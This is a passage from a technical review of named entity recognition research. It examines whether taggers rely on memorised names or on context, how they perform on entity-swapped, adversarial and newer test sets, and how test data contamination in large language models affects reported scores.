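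Some sentences may not contain enough information for anyone to classify a hidden name. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by showing people sentences with one word missing. The majority answer of three people was right in 17 of 20 cases that the context-only bi-LSTM had got right, but in only 47 of 200 that it had got wrong. The bi-LSTM found about 52% of the name tokens in CoNLL03 from context. If people's success rates held for names in general, they would classify roughly 55% of them correctly without seeing the name. The samples were small and included some ordinary words, but the estimate suggests that even a good tagger would do badly if it ignored names.

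People shown the same 200 words without their sentences classified 132 correctly. This comparison favours the word over its context because the team had chosen these cases for their unhelpful contexts. Context-only BERT was right in about half of the cases that people could not solve. Some of its advantage may come from having learned the dataset's layouts. For example, people did not realise that a name was missing before "Vigo 15 5 5 5 17 17 20", but the bi-LSTM correctly identified the football club Celta Vigo. About a third of the organisation names in the CoNLL03 test set occur in sports scores, so "context" here partly means the format of results tables.

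Another version of the bi-LSTM multiplied the word's vector and the context's vector by separate weights, which it calculated afresh for each word:

combined vector = *g*_word × word vector + *g*_context × context vector

For names, the context weight averaged 0.906 whether the tag was right or wrong, while the word weight averaged 0.831 for right tags and 0.651 for wrong ones. The network therefore tended to fail when it gave less weight to the word, as one would expect if it had trouble with unfamiliar names. But the averages do not show that the lower weight caused the errors.

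Full BERT did not always make the best use of the word and its context. If someone with the answer key chose the better of the word-only and context-only outputs for each token in the Wikipedia text, F1 would be 86.8, compared with 75.2 for BERT with the whole sentence. No real tagger could choose this well, and some of the right outputs were probably lucky guesses. On CoNLL03 the same procedure gave 92.5, no better than full BERT. Conflicts between name and context therefore seem to reduce BERT's accuracy more when the text differs from its training data.

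### Names from other countries

In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, the same researchers (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) kept the sentences of the CoNLL03 test set but replaced every person's name with a single name, such as "John Smith", and measured how well the taggers recognised people's names. They repeated this with 20 typical names from each of the 15 most populous countries, replacing first names with first names and surnames with surnames. A tagger that relied on context alone would have scored the same with every name.

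| Names in the test sentences | F1 of bi-LSTM | F1 of BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| Common US names | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Russian | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| Indian | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Nigerian | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Less typical US names, some also places or words | 90.2 | 92.3 |
| Indonesian | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 84.2 | 89.8 |

Implausible sentences alone cannot explain the losses on Vietnamese and Indonesian names, because swapping in common US names also made the sentences implausible but raised both taggers' scores. The losses were almost entirely in recall. BERT's precision stayed near 98% throughout, but its recall was 99.7% on common US names and 84.2% on Vietnamese ones.

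Scores for single names varied much more. The bi-LSTM scored 98.8 with "Jose Mari Andrada", 37.9 with "My On" and 37.8 with "Trinity Washington". The last two consist of words with other common uses in English, and "Washington" is usually a place in news text. Some of the errors therefore seem to come from memorised labels for parts of names, while others may come from a name's form. The BERT model in this experiment also ignored capital letters, so it could not distinguish "My On" from "my on".

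When the team replaced locations and organisations too, BERT's F1 over all classes fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. The bi-LSTM's fell further, from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6. Implausible text is a more serious problem with these replacements. The team matched banks with banks and newspapers with newspapers, but still produced an "Italian newspaper" called Tien Phong. The bi-LSTM tagged it as a person, although the word "newspaper" immediately before it makes the class fairly clear. When the place in a standard news dateline became "Ha Long Bay", the bi-LSTM also tagged the date as part of the location.

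A related test uses names that can belong to more than one class. In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) collected sentences that contain such names and whose context settles the class. All the taggers they tested relied too much on the name, but fine-tuned BERT models did significantly better than LSTM taggers with similar scores on standard test sets. Adding noise to the vectors of some names during training improved the results because it made the models rely more on the rest of the sentence.

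### Names chosen to be difficult

Many of the typical names from other countries may have been in BERT's pretraining data, which would make its dependence on familiar names look smaller. In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) looked for names that taggers did not recognise. They linked each name in the OntoNotes test set to its Wikidata entry and replaced it with another member of the same narrow class. For example, "Beijing" could become "Bari", since Wikidata lists both as big cities. They kept only substitutes that the tested taggers mislabelled when given the name by itself. For people's names, they combined first, middle and last names at random.

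In a separate change, they replaced some nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs around the names. They used replacements that BERT ranked between 100th and 200th, to get unusual but grammatical wording. From several altered versions of each sentence, they chose ones that lowered a bi-LSTM tagger's score.

| Tagger | Original | New names | New context words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bi-LSTM | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
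| BERT | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

RoBERTa lost 29 points with new names and 5 with new context words. Lin, Gao and colleagues conclude that taggers memorise patterns in names instead of reasoning from context. But the team replaced 93% of the names and, on average, fewer than two context words per sentence. A sentence about a person who "visits" a city also gives much the same clue if the verb becomes "tours". The two losses therefore do not show how much names and context each contribute to the model's performance.

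RoBERTa's results on the new names also show that it used context. Its recall was 63.7%, so even if it found every person and every unchanged name, it must have tagged about 46% of the other replaced names correctly. The taggers had mislabelled these names in isolation, so the surrounding sentence must have helped, although a name on its own is also an odd input for a tagger.

Some of the new names were difficult for reasons unrelated to memory. "New Year" became "Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State", whose boundaries are much harder to find. For about 9% of the replaced names, RoBERTa gave the right class but the wrong span. Class errors increased most between the two OntoNotes classes for places, one for countries and cities and the other for features such as mountains. A reader could rarely tell from the sentence alone which of the two an unfamiliar place belongs to.

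Training on altered names helped only slightly. When the team replaced the letters of training names with random ones, RoBERTa's F1 on the new names rose from 63.4 to 66.3, with no loss on the original test set. When they instead swapped names between training sentences, it rose to 64.7. If memorising names had been the main obstacle, making it useless during training should have helped more.

### Training on scrambled names

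All these experiments alter only the test data, so the tagger keeps whatever it learned in training. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, altered the training data as well, so that BERT could learn to work without a particular source of information. They used ACE2005, in which annotators marked names, pronouns and phrases such as "the president".

In one version, they replaced each name with a random string of words taken from text and used the same string every time the name occurred, so "Putin" might become "the united" everywhere. The form of a name then no longer indicates its class, but memorising it still helps. In a second version, they gave every mention its own random string, so "Putin" might be "the united" in one sentence and "which girl" in another. BERT can then rely only on the context, because neither the form of a name nor memorising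 it helps.

| Version of ACE2005 | Form of names useful | Memory of names useful | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 81.8 |
| One random string per name | No | Yes | 62.3 |
| New random string for every mention | No | No | 51.6 |

BERT kept 63% of its original score with context alone. (The paper's table gives the loss as 34%, but its scores imply 37%.) This probably understates the value of context, because replacement strings such as "which girl" look like ordinary text and mislead the model. A meaningless but capitalised string would have been a fairer replacement.

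The first version gives clear evidence of name memorisation. BERT's precision was 82.5% on strings that had occurred in training, almost the same as the 83.4% it reached with real names, but only 38.3% on strings that had not. BERT had learned that "the united" was a person even though nothing in the string suggests it.

The same experiment shows how much BERT relies on the form of new names. With real names, its recall was 89.1% on names from the training data and 79.1% on new ones. With random strings, recall fell to 76.3% and 46.7%. The loss was much larger on new names, where BERT could not use memory to make up for the missing form. Recognising an unseen name in ordinary text is therefore not evidence that a tagger understood the sentence, since part of the name, such as "-ov" or "Street", may have been enough to identify it.

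Lin, Lu and colleagues also argue that repeated names make a tagger worse at learning from context. On strings absent from the training data, BERT's recall was 54.0% when every mention had its own string and 46.7% when strings recurred. But the two figures come from different sets of mentions. The first covers practically the whole test set, including pronouns and the most frequent names, while the second covers only names that were already rare. The gap therefore doesn't establish that memorisation hinders learning from context, because the frequent mentions may have easier contexts. Scoring both taggers on the same positions in the text would show whether repetition itself lowers recall.

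In a further experiment, the team varied the number of sentences and the number of names separately. They kept only some of the training sentences, copied them, and filled the copies with all the original names. Keeping more than about 30% of the sentences did not noticeably improve F1 on persons, organisations and political places. When they instead kept all the sentences and varied the number of different names, adding names continued to help. These results suggest that variety in names matters more than variety in sentences, at least when a tagger starts with thousands of examples. A similar comparison, between 50 different places and five repeated ones, would clarify the results on scarce classes.

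### Measuring the information in each part

A different approach is to measure how well each part predicts the class. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust NER Datasets*, fine-tuned one BERT model on names without sentences and another on sentences with the name masked. Both had to predict the class of the name. For each example, the information that an input supplies is

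information = log₂ *p*(correct class | input) − log₂ *p*(correct class | no input)

Suppose a quarter of all names are locations, so a model with no input gives that class a probability of 0.25. If the name-only model gives "Baghdad" a probability of 0.97 for location, the name supplies 1.96 bits. If the context-only model gives the blank after "heads for" a probability of 0.5, the context supplies 1 bit. If "Thungapuram" replaces "Baghdad" and the name-only model gives it a probability of 0.125, the name supplies −1 bit, while the context still supplies 1 bit. A negative value means the prediction from that input is worse than one based on class frequencies alone.

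On average, the name supplied more information than the context in all six datasets the team examined, including CoNLL03, JNLPBA and WNUT17, though both were informative in most cases. The table sorts the training mentions by whether the two amounts of information differ by more than half a bit.

| Dataset | Name more informative | About equal | Context more informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
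| WNUT17 | 29% | 45% | 26% |

In CoNLL03, a tagger can therefore usually reach the right answer either way, so its accuracy on ordinary examples is weak evidence of which way it took. The measure covers only the choice of class, since the models already have the name's position. It also combines the effects of memory and form, because both make a name easier to classify.

Ma, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 random examples and then added 1,000 of one kind, to see which kind teaches a tagger to use context. Adding examples with a more informative context raised F1 on CoNLL03 sentences with mostly unseen names from 64.3 to 68.0, while adding examples with a more informative name lowered it to 63.8. All the additions raised F1 on the ordinary test set by about the same amount, less than half a point. The result fits the idea that taggers learn to use context when the name is not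 enough. The helpful examples may instead have worked because they contained more unusual names, which the researchers describe as often rare, complicated or ambiguous.

Changing the contexts had a larger effect. When the team replaced the least informative 40% of training contexts with more informative ones, BERT's F1 rose from 70.9 to 78.4 on mostly unseen names and from 44.5 to 55.7 on a version with ambiguous names. It fell from 91.2 to 89.7 on the ordinary test set, where the text was more familiar. A tagger's dependence on names therefore comes partly from its training data.

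These experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers doubt whether the results carry over to larger ones. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports an early test of larger models, in which text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model prompted without examples, scored 37.0 on the original ACE2005 sentences and 69.9 on versions with unfamiliar names. This is puzzling because unfamiliar names can hardly be easier in themselves. The original labels include pronouns and common nouns, which a model given no examples is unlikely to mark, so the change may have brought the labels closer to what the model marks by default.

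More recently, Sarkar and colleagues applied the same measure of information to their Sanskrit data, using a fine-tuned version of MuRIL-large, a model for Indian languages. They found the opposite of the English pattern, with names giving negative information on average and context giving positive information. The gap was larger for 18 narrow classes than for five broad ones. Because the test set is weighted towards rare names, names the model had memorised often did not help. Together, the English and Sanskrit results suggest that the balance between name and context depends on the dataset as much as on the model.

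### The same kind of news, 24 years later

Artificial swaps may produce names that seldom occur in practice, whereas the names in the news change naturally over time. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, collected Reuters articles from 5 to 7 December 2020, the same days of the year as nearly all the CoNLL03 test articles from 1996. They labelled about the same amount of text under the CoNLL03 rules. The resulting dataset, CoNLL++, keeps the genre the same, unlike WNUT17.

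To check that they applied the old rules consistently, they mixed articles from the 1996 test set with the new ones and labelled both. Their labels for the old articles matched the original ones with an F1 of 95.5. They then fine-tuned more than 20 taggers on the 1996 training data and tested them on both sets, averaging five runs for most.

| Tagger | F1 on 1996 news | F1 on 2020 news | Difference |
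|---|---|---|---|
| bi-LSTM with GloVe | 91.00 | 72.57 | −18.43 |
| Stanford NER | 88.28 | 76.58 | −11.70 |
| ELMo | 92.36 | 87.08 | −5.28 |
| Flair | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.15 |
| BERT-base | 91.38 | 87.73 | −3.65 |
| BERT-large | 91.77 | 89.93 | −1.84 |
| RoBERTa-base | 92.08 | 93.13 | +1.05 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.59 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 92.59 | 93.21 | +0.62 |
| LUKE | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.04 |

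The older taggers scored much lower on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 test set, BERT scored a little lower, and RoBERTa, the largest T5 and LUKE (a model based on RoBERTa) showed no drop. RoBERTa-base scored slightly below Flair on the 1996 test set but nearly 6 points above it on the 2020 articles.

The new articles may be slightly easier or more accurately labelled than the old ones, so a small gain could hide a small loss. They also contain fewer names, 4,007 compared with 5,648, mainly because the 1996 set has many pages of sports results and betting odds. Liu and Ritter report that removing these pages did not affect the results.

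Besides old names, repeated use of the same test set could explain the losses. Developers had compared taggers on the 1996 set for nearly 20 years and may have chosen designs that happened to suit it. If so, improvements on the old set should bring smaller improvements on the new one. Liu and Ritter instead found that, across the taggers, each extra point on the 1996 articles went with about 2.7 extra points on the 2020 articles.

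As a second check, they randomly divided the original CoNLL03 articles into new training, development and test sets. If the taggers had overfitted the old test set, they should have scored lower on the new one. Nearly all scored higher, and the bi-LSTM with GloVe rose from 91.0 to 93.3. However, the original test articles date from more than three months after the training articles, while a random division mixes the dates. The new test set therefore probably shared more names and stories with its training data, which would raise scores and could conceal some overfitting.

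The best evidence for an effect of time comes from changing the pretraining text. ELMo and Flair were first pretrained on news from about 2007 to 2011. Liu and Ritter pretrained them again on a billion tokens of news from 2016 to 2019, then fine-tuned them on the same labelled articles from 1996. ELMo's F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8 and hardly changed on the 1996 articles, so the gap between the two scores shrank from 5.3 points to 1.3. Flair's gap shrank from 5.2 points to 2.5, partly because its score on the 1996 articles fell.

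The evidence for RoBERTa is much weaker. The team made a separate model for each year from 2007 to 2019 by continuing RoBERTa's pretraining on news from that year alone. Models trained on later news tended to do better on the new articles relative to the old (a correlation of 0.55). But the scores on the 2020 articles ranged only from 92.7 to 93.3, about as much as repeated runs of one model vary. Without the 2019 model, the correlation falls to about 0.3.

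Implementation details, as well as date, affected how much the older taggers lost. Two bi-LSTM taggers with the same overall design and GloVe vectors lost 18 and 6 points. More labelled examples helped Flair, whose relative loss shrank from 9% with a tenth of the training data to 5.6% with all of it. RoBERTa-base did as well on the new articles as on the old ones, even with a tenth of the data.

These experiments separate the effect of time from that of reusing a test set, but they don't isolate the effect of new names, because the articles from December 2020 also have new topics and vocabulary. Swapping the names between the 1996 and 2020 articles would show how much of the loss comes from the names.

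RoBERTa's results on the 2020 articles contrast sharply with its 29-point loss in the RockNER experiment. That experiment used names that taggers had already failed to recognise, whereas new names in the news are often more ordinary in form. For example, the 2020 articles mention Linda Thomas-Greenfield, whose first name alone suggests a person. RoBERTa's pretraining text also ran into 2019, so it may have included many of the people and companies that were new since 1996.

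## Large language models and names already met in pretraining

In the experiments so far, an unseen name has nearly always meant one that was absent from the fine-tuning data. RoBERTa's results on the 2020 news articles already cast doubt on that definition, and it fits large language models even less well. The trillions of words from the internet used to pretrain a model may include dozens of articles about Rolf Ekeus, even if "Ekeus" was never labelled as a person in its training data.

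A model's pretraining data may contain the "unseen" test names in other text, from which the model can learn what they refer to. The data may also contain the test sentences themselves, or the published test file with its labels. Each of these makes the names easier to recognise and so narrows the performance gap between seen and unseen names. A small gap in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises new names.

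### Test sentences and labels in the pretraining data

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) sorts contamination by what the model has read. In guideline contamination, the model has read the instructions for annotators, which are often public even when the data set is not. The ACE2005 data, for example, requires a paid licence, but its guidelines are online. In raw text contamination, the model has read the data set's sentences without their labels. The MultiCoNER competition took much of its text from Wikipedia, where links show where many names begin and end, so a model that has read Wikipedia's markup has already seen some of the answers. In annotation contamination, the model has read the labels themselves.

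Leaked test labels invalidate a result completely. Leaked training labels do less harm, since other systems train on the same labels, but they invalidate any claim that a model did the task with no examples or only a few.

Sainz and colleagues looked for leaked labels by asking models to write out the data. Three models, including ChatGPT, reproduced the opening of the CoNLL03 training file with its labels. According to *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, a post by their Basque research centre, HiTZ, ChatGPT could also generate the validation and test files, including annotation errors such as "China" labelled as a person. These errors are the best evidence of leaked labels, because a model that worked out the labels for itself would be unlikely to make the same mistakes in the same places.

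HiTZ also notes that ChatGPT's published score on CoNLL03 rose by almost 9 points between two papers in 2023. Users who test a model through a company's website give the company the test sentences, which it may later train on. But a better prompt or an ordinary model update could also explain the rise.

It is harder to say how much a leaked file raises a score. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 67.5 on CoNLL03 in Zhang, Lan and colleagues' test without examples. A model that looked up each test sentence in a stored copy of the file would score close to 100. Evidently, a model that can continue a file from its opening lines does not necessarily use that file when given a single sentence and different instructions. A leaked file could still help in smaller ways, for example by teaching the model the dataset's labelling conventions.

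When a model's training data is secret, Sainz and colleagues propose measuring contamination as the share of examples the model reproduces when given the examples just before them. If a model reproduced 345 of the 3,453 CoNLL03 test sentences, its contamination would be about 10%. This share is a minimum, because a model may have trained on a sentence without being able to repeat it. They say it is an open question whether such a sentence still raises the model's test score.

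Their evidence concerns CoNLL03, not WNUT17, which has also been public since 2017. Because WNUT17's texts came from public websites, a model could have been trained on the comments but not the labelled file. HiTZ's *LM Contamination Index*, a public list of contamination cases, calls a dataset "contaminated" if someone has found it in the pretraining data or a model can generate examples from it. Its middle category, "suspicious", covers doubtful cases, in which a model can give some detail of the dataset's structure but there is no clear evidence of contamination.

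Developers of NER systems often cannot check whether a model saw their test data in pretraining. *CoNLL#* (2024), which presents a corrected version of the CoNLL03 test set, states that current models probably saw the original in pretraining, and that this may explain their high scores. *GoLLIE* started from Code-LLaMA, a model trained on computer code, without access to its training data. The paper raises the concern that this data may have included test sets, because researchers upload them to the same sites that host code. It argues that contamination would affect *GoLLIE* and the baseline equally, because both used the same pretrained model. This is mostly convincing, although a model that had already been trained on a dataset's guidelines might gain more from a method that puts guidelines in the prompt.

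### Estimating how familiar a name is

Leaked test data is the most obvious problem, but a name can appear in a model's pretraining text even if the test data does not. BERT is convenient for studying this because its pretraining text is known. *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition* (Epure and Hennequin, 2023) used it to estimate how familiar each test name was, and compared BERT's results with people's.

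Epure and Hennequin took requests for music recommendations from Reddit, such as "looking for music similar to yamashita", and removed capital letters and most punctuation to make them resemble transcribed voice requests. The task was to find artists and titles of works. Nine colleagues at the streaming company Deezer each labelled 600 requests without looking anything up, and marked whether they already knew each name or had deduced it from the sentence. A tenth did the same in a trial. Epure and Hennequin prepared the correct labels themselves, using search engines and the full Reddit posts.

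They estimated BERT's exposure to a name *e* by its popularity in Wikipedia:

exposure(*e*) = log |*S*| − log rank(*e*) if *e* is in Wikipedia, and 0 otherwise

Here *S* is the set of all named entities in Wikipedia, and the most frequently mentioned one has rank 1. If there were 4 million entities, the one ranked 4,000th would have an exposure of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, and the one ranked 3 millionth about 0.3. The Beatles and Elvis were among the names with the highest exposure.

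Only 11% to 15% of the distinct test names occurred in the fine-tuning data, but BERT had probably encountered 43% to 51% of them in pretraining. At least one annotator knew 24% to 30% of them. Classifying names as seen or unseen by the conventional count, which uses only the fine-tuning data, therefore gives little indication of which names BERT had read.

Epure and Hennequin then counted a name as seen if it was in the fine-tuning data or had an exposure above 1. They counted it as unseen if its exposure was zero and no annotator had known it, and left out the names in between. Recall was as follows:

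| Names | Found by | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | BERT | 86% | 74% | 12 |
| Artists | People | 77% | 63% | 14 |
| Titles | BERT | 81% | 69% | 12 |
| Titles | People | 74% | 66% | 8 |

They conclude that BERT relies partly on memorisation but also significantly on context. The claim about context is well supported, since BERT found more than two thirds of unfamiliar titles in lowercase text.

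The first part is less certain, because people had a gap of about the same size, which BERT's pretraining cannot explain. Some of the human gap also comes from knowing famous names, and the unseen group by definition excludes every name that an annotator knew. But unfamiliar names may be harder in themselves. One request listed the artists "sales" and "porches" among song titles such as "mood" and "off and on", with nothing to separate them. If part of the human gap comes from such cases, part of BERT's does too.

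BERT's recall was higher than people's in every row. Epure and Hennequin attribute this partly to the number of names BERT had already seen. Practice probably helped too, since BERT had trained on nearly 2,000 other requests with correct labels, while the annotators had written guidelines and a half-hour workshop. BERT was also more likely to label words as names, including wrongly, and its precision on titles was 67%, compared with 78% for people.

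The exposure estimates are also rough. In a check of 300 names, the program had handled 82% correctly and linked another 14% to the wrong musical entity. The estimates also leave out the books in BERT's pretraining data. Some names with zero estimated exposure therefore probably appeared in BERT's pretraining data, which would make the measured gap too small. Finally, the seen group mixes names from pretraining with names from fine-tuning, so the table cannot show which kind of exposure mattered.

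When the pretraining text is open, researchers can count the names in it. *Critical Confabulation* (2025), a study of how models write about little-known people, searched a whole training corpus for its candidate names in a single pass. It treated a name as unseen if it occurred fewer than 100 times, which left 322 names. For a study of NER, that threshold would be too high, since a single training name can affect how a tagger handles similar ones. String counts also overstate a model's exposure to an obscure John Smith, because they include every other John Smith in the corpus.

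### Arbitrary symbols in place of class names

Zhan and colleagues addressed the question for large models with a different method that requires no knowledge of the pretraining data. They fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA. All eight scored between 93.15 and 93.85 on CoNLL03 when they wrote the labels in brackets inside the sentence. To test whether the models had merely memorised which label goes with which name, the team replaced the labels with arbitrary letters. In "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend", "Havel" and "Albright" became B and "Czech" became D. The team fine-tuned the models on the new labels, once with an explanation of each letter in the prompt and once without.

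F1 hardly changed. On CoNLL03, the average change was −0.17 with explanations and +0.01 without. On CleanCoNLL, the corrected version of the dataset, the changes were −0.04 and +0.02. In a second test, the models received five labelled examples and no fine-tuning, and scored far lower than after fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels.

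The symbol test cannot support that conclusion. A tagger could have learned in pretraining what kind of thing each famous name refers to, for example that Havel is a person, and could label names without using the rest of the sentence. During fine-tuning it would see the letter B beside thousands of names it already associated with people, and it would need only a few of them to learn what B stands for. It would then score exactly as well with letters as with the original labels. The test could only detect a model that had stored the literal string "PER" beside "Havel" and could not translate "PER" into B, and even that model would probably learn the translation from the training sentences.

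The low scores with five examples are also ambiguous. A model may recognise every name in a sentence and still lose points because its output does not follow the dataset's conventions or the required format. Prompted models score much higher on CoNLL03 when they get better examples, as GPT-4o did with eight chosen sentences instead of five random ones. Zhan and colleagues' own comparison table lists GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at 90 to 91 without fine-tuning. The lowest of these scores is labelled "zero-shot", probably by mistake, because Bai and colleagues describe the method behind these scores as using a trained BERT tagger to retrieve labelled examples.

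CleanCoNLL has the same sentences, names and great majority of labels as a dataset that has been online for two decades. Its corrections changed only about 7% of the annotations. To guard against contamination, users have to rebuild it on their own computers from the original corpus and a set of corrections. This makes a finished copy unlikely to be in anyone's pretraining data, but models may still have seen most of its contents.

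Examples of errors in the same paper suggest that the models use prior knowledge of names. In "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", an older BERT-based system missed the rugby player's name and Llama 3.1 8B found it, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to Llama's world knowledge. In a sentence about "Permian cash prices", Llama labelled "Permian" as a location, apparently from prior knowledge of the region in Texas, while the annotators had chosen miscellaneous. Wrong classes made up 38% of Llama's errors and 29% of the older system's, while missed names made up 14% of Llama's and 46% of the older system's. This pattern would fit a model that recognises many names but sometimes labels them according to prior knowledge instead of the dataset's rules. These results don't prove that, though, since an Italian first name and the verb "recalled" might have been enough to identify Cuttitta.

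The symbol experiment shows that meaningful class names add nothing when a model is fine-tuned on thousands of examples per class. In the experiments on scarce classes, such names helped a good deal.

### Seen and unseen names in a Sanskrit epic

Unlike Zhan and colleagues, Sarkar and colleagues scored seen and unseen names separately, using their collection of names from the *Mahābhārata*. Their results were much less favourable to fine-tuned models. They compared a tagger with hand-designed features (a CRF), four fine-tuned neural models and three prompted ones. Two open models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (12 billion), were both fine-tuned and prompted, but the team could only prompt Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model from Google. Each prompt included five labelled examples, chosen from the training data for their similarity to the test verse.

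The table gives recall with five broad classes and with 18 narrow ones. A test mention counts as seen only if it exactly matches a training name, so about half of the mentions are unseen.

| Model | Seen, broad | Unseen, broad | Seen, narrow | Unseen, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 71.9% | 8.8% | 63.7% | 4.6% |
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 24.0% | 72.5% | 18.3% |
| ByT5-Sanskrit, fine-tuned | 81.9% | 22.4% | 71.3% | 13.7% |
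| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 25.1% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 4, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 27.2% | 68.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, prompted | 30.4% | 17.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 4, prompted | 59.3% | 26.5% | 46.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned neural models found about four fifths of the seen names and a quarter of the unseen ones. Sarkar and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the models rely heavily on memorisation. Gemma's two rows are the most useful evidence because they show the same pretrained model with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its recall by 18 points on seen names, whose labels it had been shown, and by less than one point on unseen names.

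But Gemma's gap was already 33 points before fine-tuning, when it could not have memorised the training labels, and Gemini's was 19 points without fine-tuning. Other differences between seen and unseen names must therefore matter too. The retrieved examples sometimes contain the test name with its label. Seen names are also on average more frequent in the epic, so a model is more likely to know them from pretraining. Choosing test verses with rare names probably makes the difference larger than in an ordinary chapter.

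Fine-tuning raised Gemma's precision from 48.0% to 78.7%, a gain that recall alone does not show. The fine-tuned version found about as many new names as the prompted one but marked far fewer ordinary words as names. Part of that difference is due to the prompt, which told the model to mark anything doubtful.

Gemini had the same instructions, and it too proposed many names. The test set has 21,499 mentions. From the published precision and recall with broad classes, the approximate counts are:

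| | Proposed | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 14,000 | 11,200 | 2,800 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 24,900 | 16,500 | 8,400 |
| Difference | 10,800 | 5,300 | 5,500 |

About half of Gemini's additional proposals were correct, so proposing more names explains some, but not most, of its recall on unseen names. Gemma, prompted with the same instructions, found only 26.5% of the unseen names. Gemini also had the highest F1 of all the models, at 71.1, compared with 63.8 for the best fine-tuned model.

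Gemini also did better on the test set's 1,227 mentions where a name's usual class was wrong for the verse. With narrow classes, it found and correctly classified 59.5% of them and mislabelled 27.1%, compared with 31.8% and 32.1% for fine-tuned Qwen. Part of Gemini's advantage was again that it missed fewer names, but it also correctly classified 69% of the names it found, compared with 50% for Qwen. A model that has not been trained on the labels cannot have learned a name's usual class from them, though it may have learned one from other text.

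### What Gemini may have known already

Gemini may have scored 67% on unseen names because it generalises far better than the fine-tuned models, or because its pretraining data included text about the characters. The *Mahābhārata* is freely available in Sanskrit and in translation. The labels derive from Søren Sørensen's 1904 index of its names, which is now online and includes a short description of each entry. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have been in Gemini's pretraining data, and point out that their classes differ from those in existing annotations.

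New classes rule out contamination from the labels, since no model could have been trained on them before they existed, but the names may still have appeared in pretraining text. A model pretrained on text that says Citraratha is the king of the Gandharvas, a people of celestial musicians, can put him in the class of semi-divine beings without having seen the class before. Broad classes require even less knowledge, because 76% of the test mentions are persons and the task is mostly to recognise that a word is a name.

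The open models may also have been trained on the epic. If so, the difference between them and Gemini would partly reflect how much of it each model retained, and larger models generally retain more. The results do not distinguish this explanation from better use of the verse. Replacing the characters' names with invented Sanskrit ones in the same verses would help to separate the two, because Gemini's training data cannot have included the invented characters.

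Sanskrit nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence. If the training data contain only the subject form "śaunakaḥ", an exact string comparison counts "śaunakasya" ("of Śaunaka") as unseen. The same happens with descriptive names such as "Kuntīputra" ("son of Kuntī"). Many of the mentions counted as unseen may therefore be familiar names in a new form.

This makes the fine-tuned models' recall of 22% to 27% look worse, because they had learned some of the missed names with another ending. It also makes Gemini's 67% less impressive as a measure of performance on genuinely new names. Sorting mentions by dictionary form would remove the problem, and the data needed to do this exist.

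The labels also limit how high any score could go. When a second Sanskrit scholar labelled 1,000 of the test verses, the two scholars agreed on which words form a name with an F1 of 81.1. For finding names, regardless of class, Gemini had an F1 of 76.3 and the fine-tuned models had between 66 and 68. The second scholar had never used Sørensen's index, so the comparison suggests that some names are hard to spot without it.

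### GPT-4o with examples in the prompt

Bai and colleagues score GPT-4o separately on seen and unseen names in five English datasets. Their method, DEER, puts eight training sentences into each prompt, favouring those that share likely name words with the test sentence. It then prompts the model to recheck doubtful words. The researchers also split unseen names into those made up entirely of words from the training data and those with at least one new word.

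| Dataset | Seen names | Unseen names, all words seen | Unseen names with a new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03, news | 95.7 | 87.7 | 92.1 |
| OntoNotes, mixed text | 89.6 | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| NCBI-disease | 91.4 | 66.5 | 81.0 |
| BC2GM, genes and proteins | 88.4 | 60.1 | 75.0 |
| TweetNER7, tweets | 74.9 | 46.9 | 58.3 |

In all five datasets, GPT-4o did worse on new combinations of familiar words than on names with an unfamiliar word, so novelty alone does not explain which names were hard. A plausible reason is that a new word often stands out as a name, like a surname or a chemical term, whereas familiar words also have other uses and labels. Kim and Kang traced some of BioBERT's errors on new disease names to the earlier labels of familiar words. The examples in GPT-4o's prompt may have the same effect by showing a word as part of a shorter name or outside any name.

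GPT-4o was not fine-tuned for these tests, so its advantage on seen names can't come from weights adjusted to the training labels. It can copy a label from an example in the prompt, and the retrieval method, DEER, is likely to include an example with the same name. Bai and colleagues also ran a simpler method, KATE, which picks examples by the overall meaning of the sentence. On NCBI-disease, switching from KATE to DEER raised the score on seen names from 88.7 to 91.4, and on names with a new word from 70.3 to 81.0. The larger gain on names with a new word shows that better examples did more than supply labels to copy. Much of that gain probably comes from DEER's special attention to unfamiliar words, for which it retrieves examples with similar neighbouring words.

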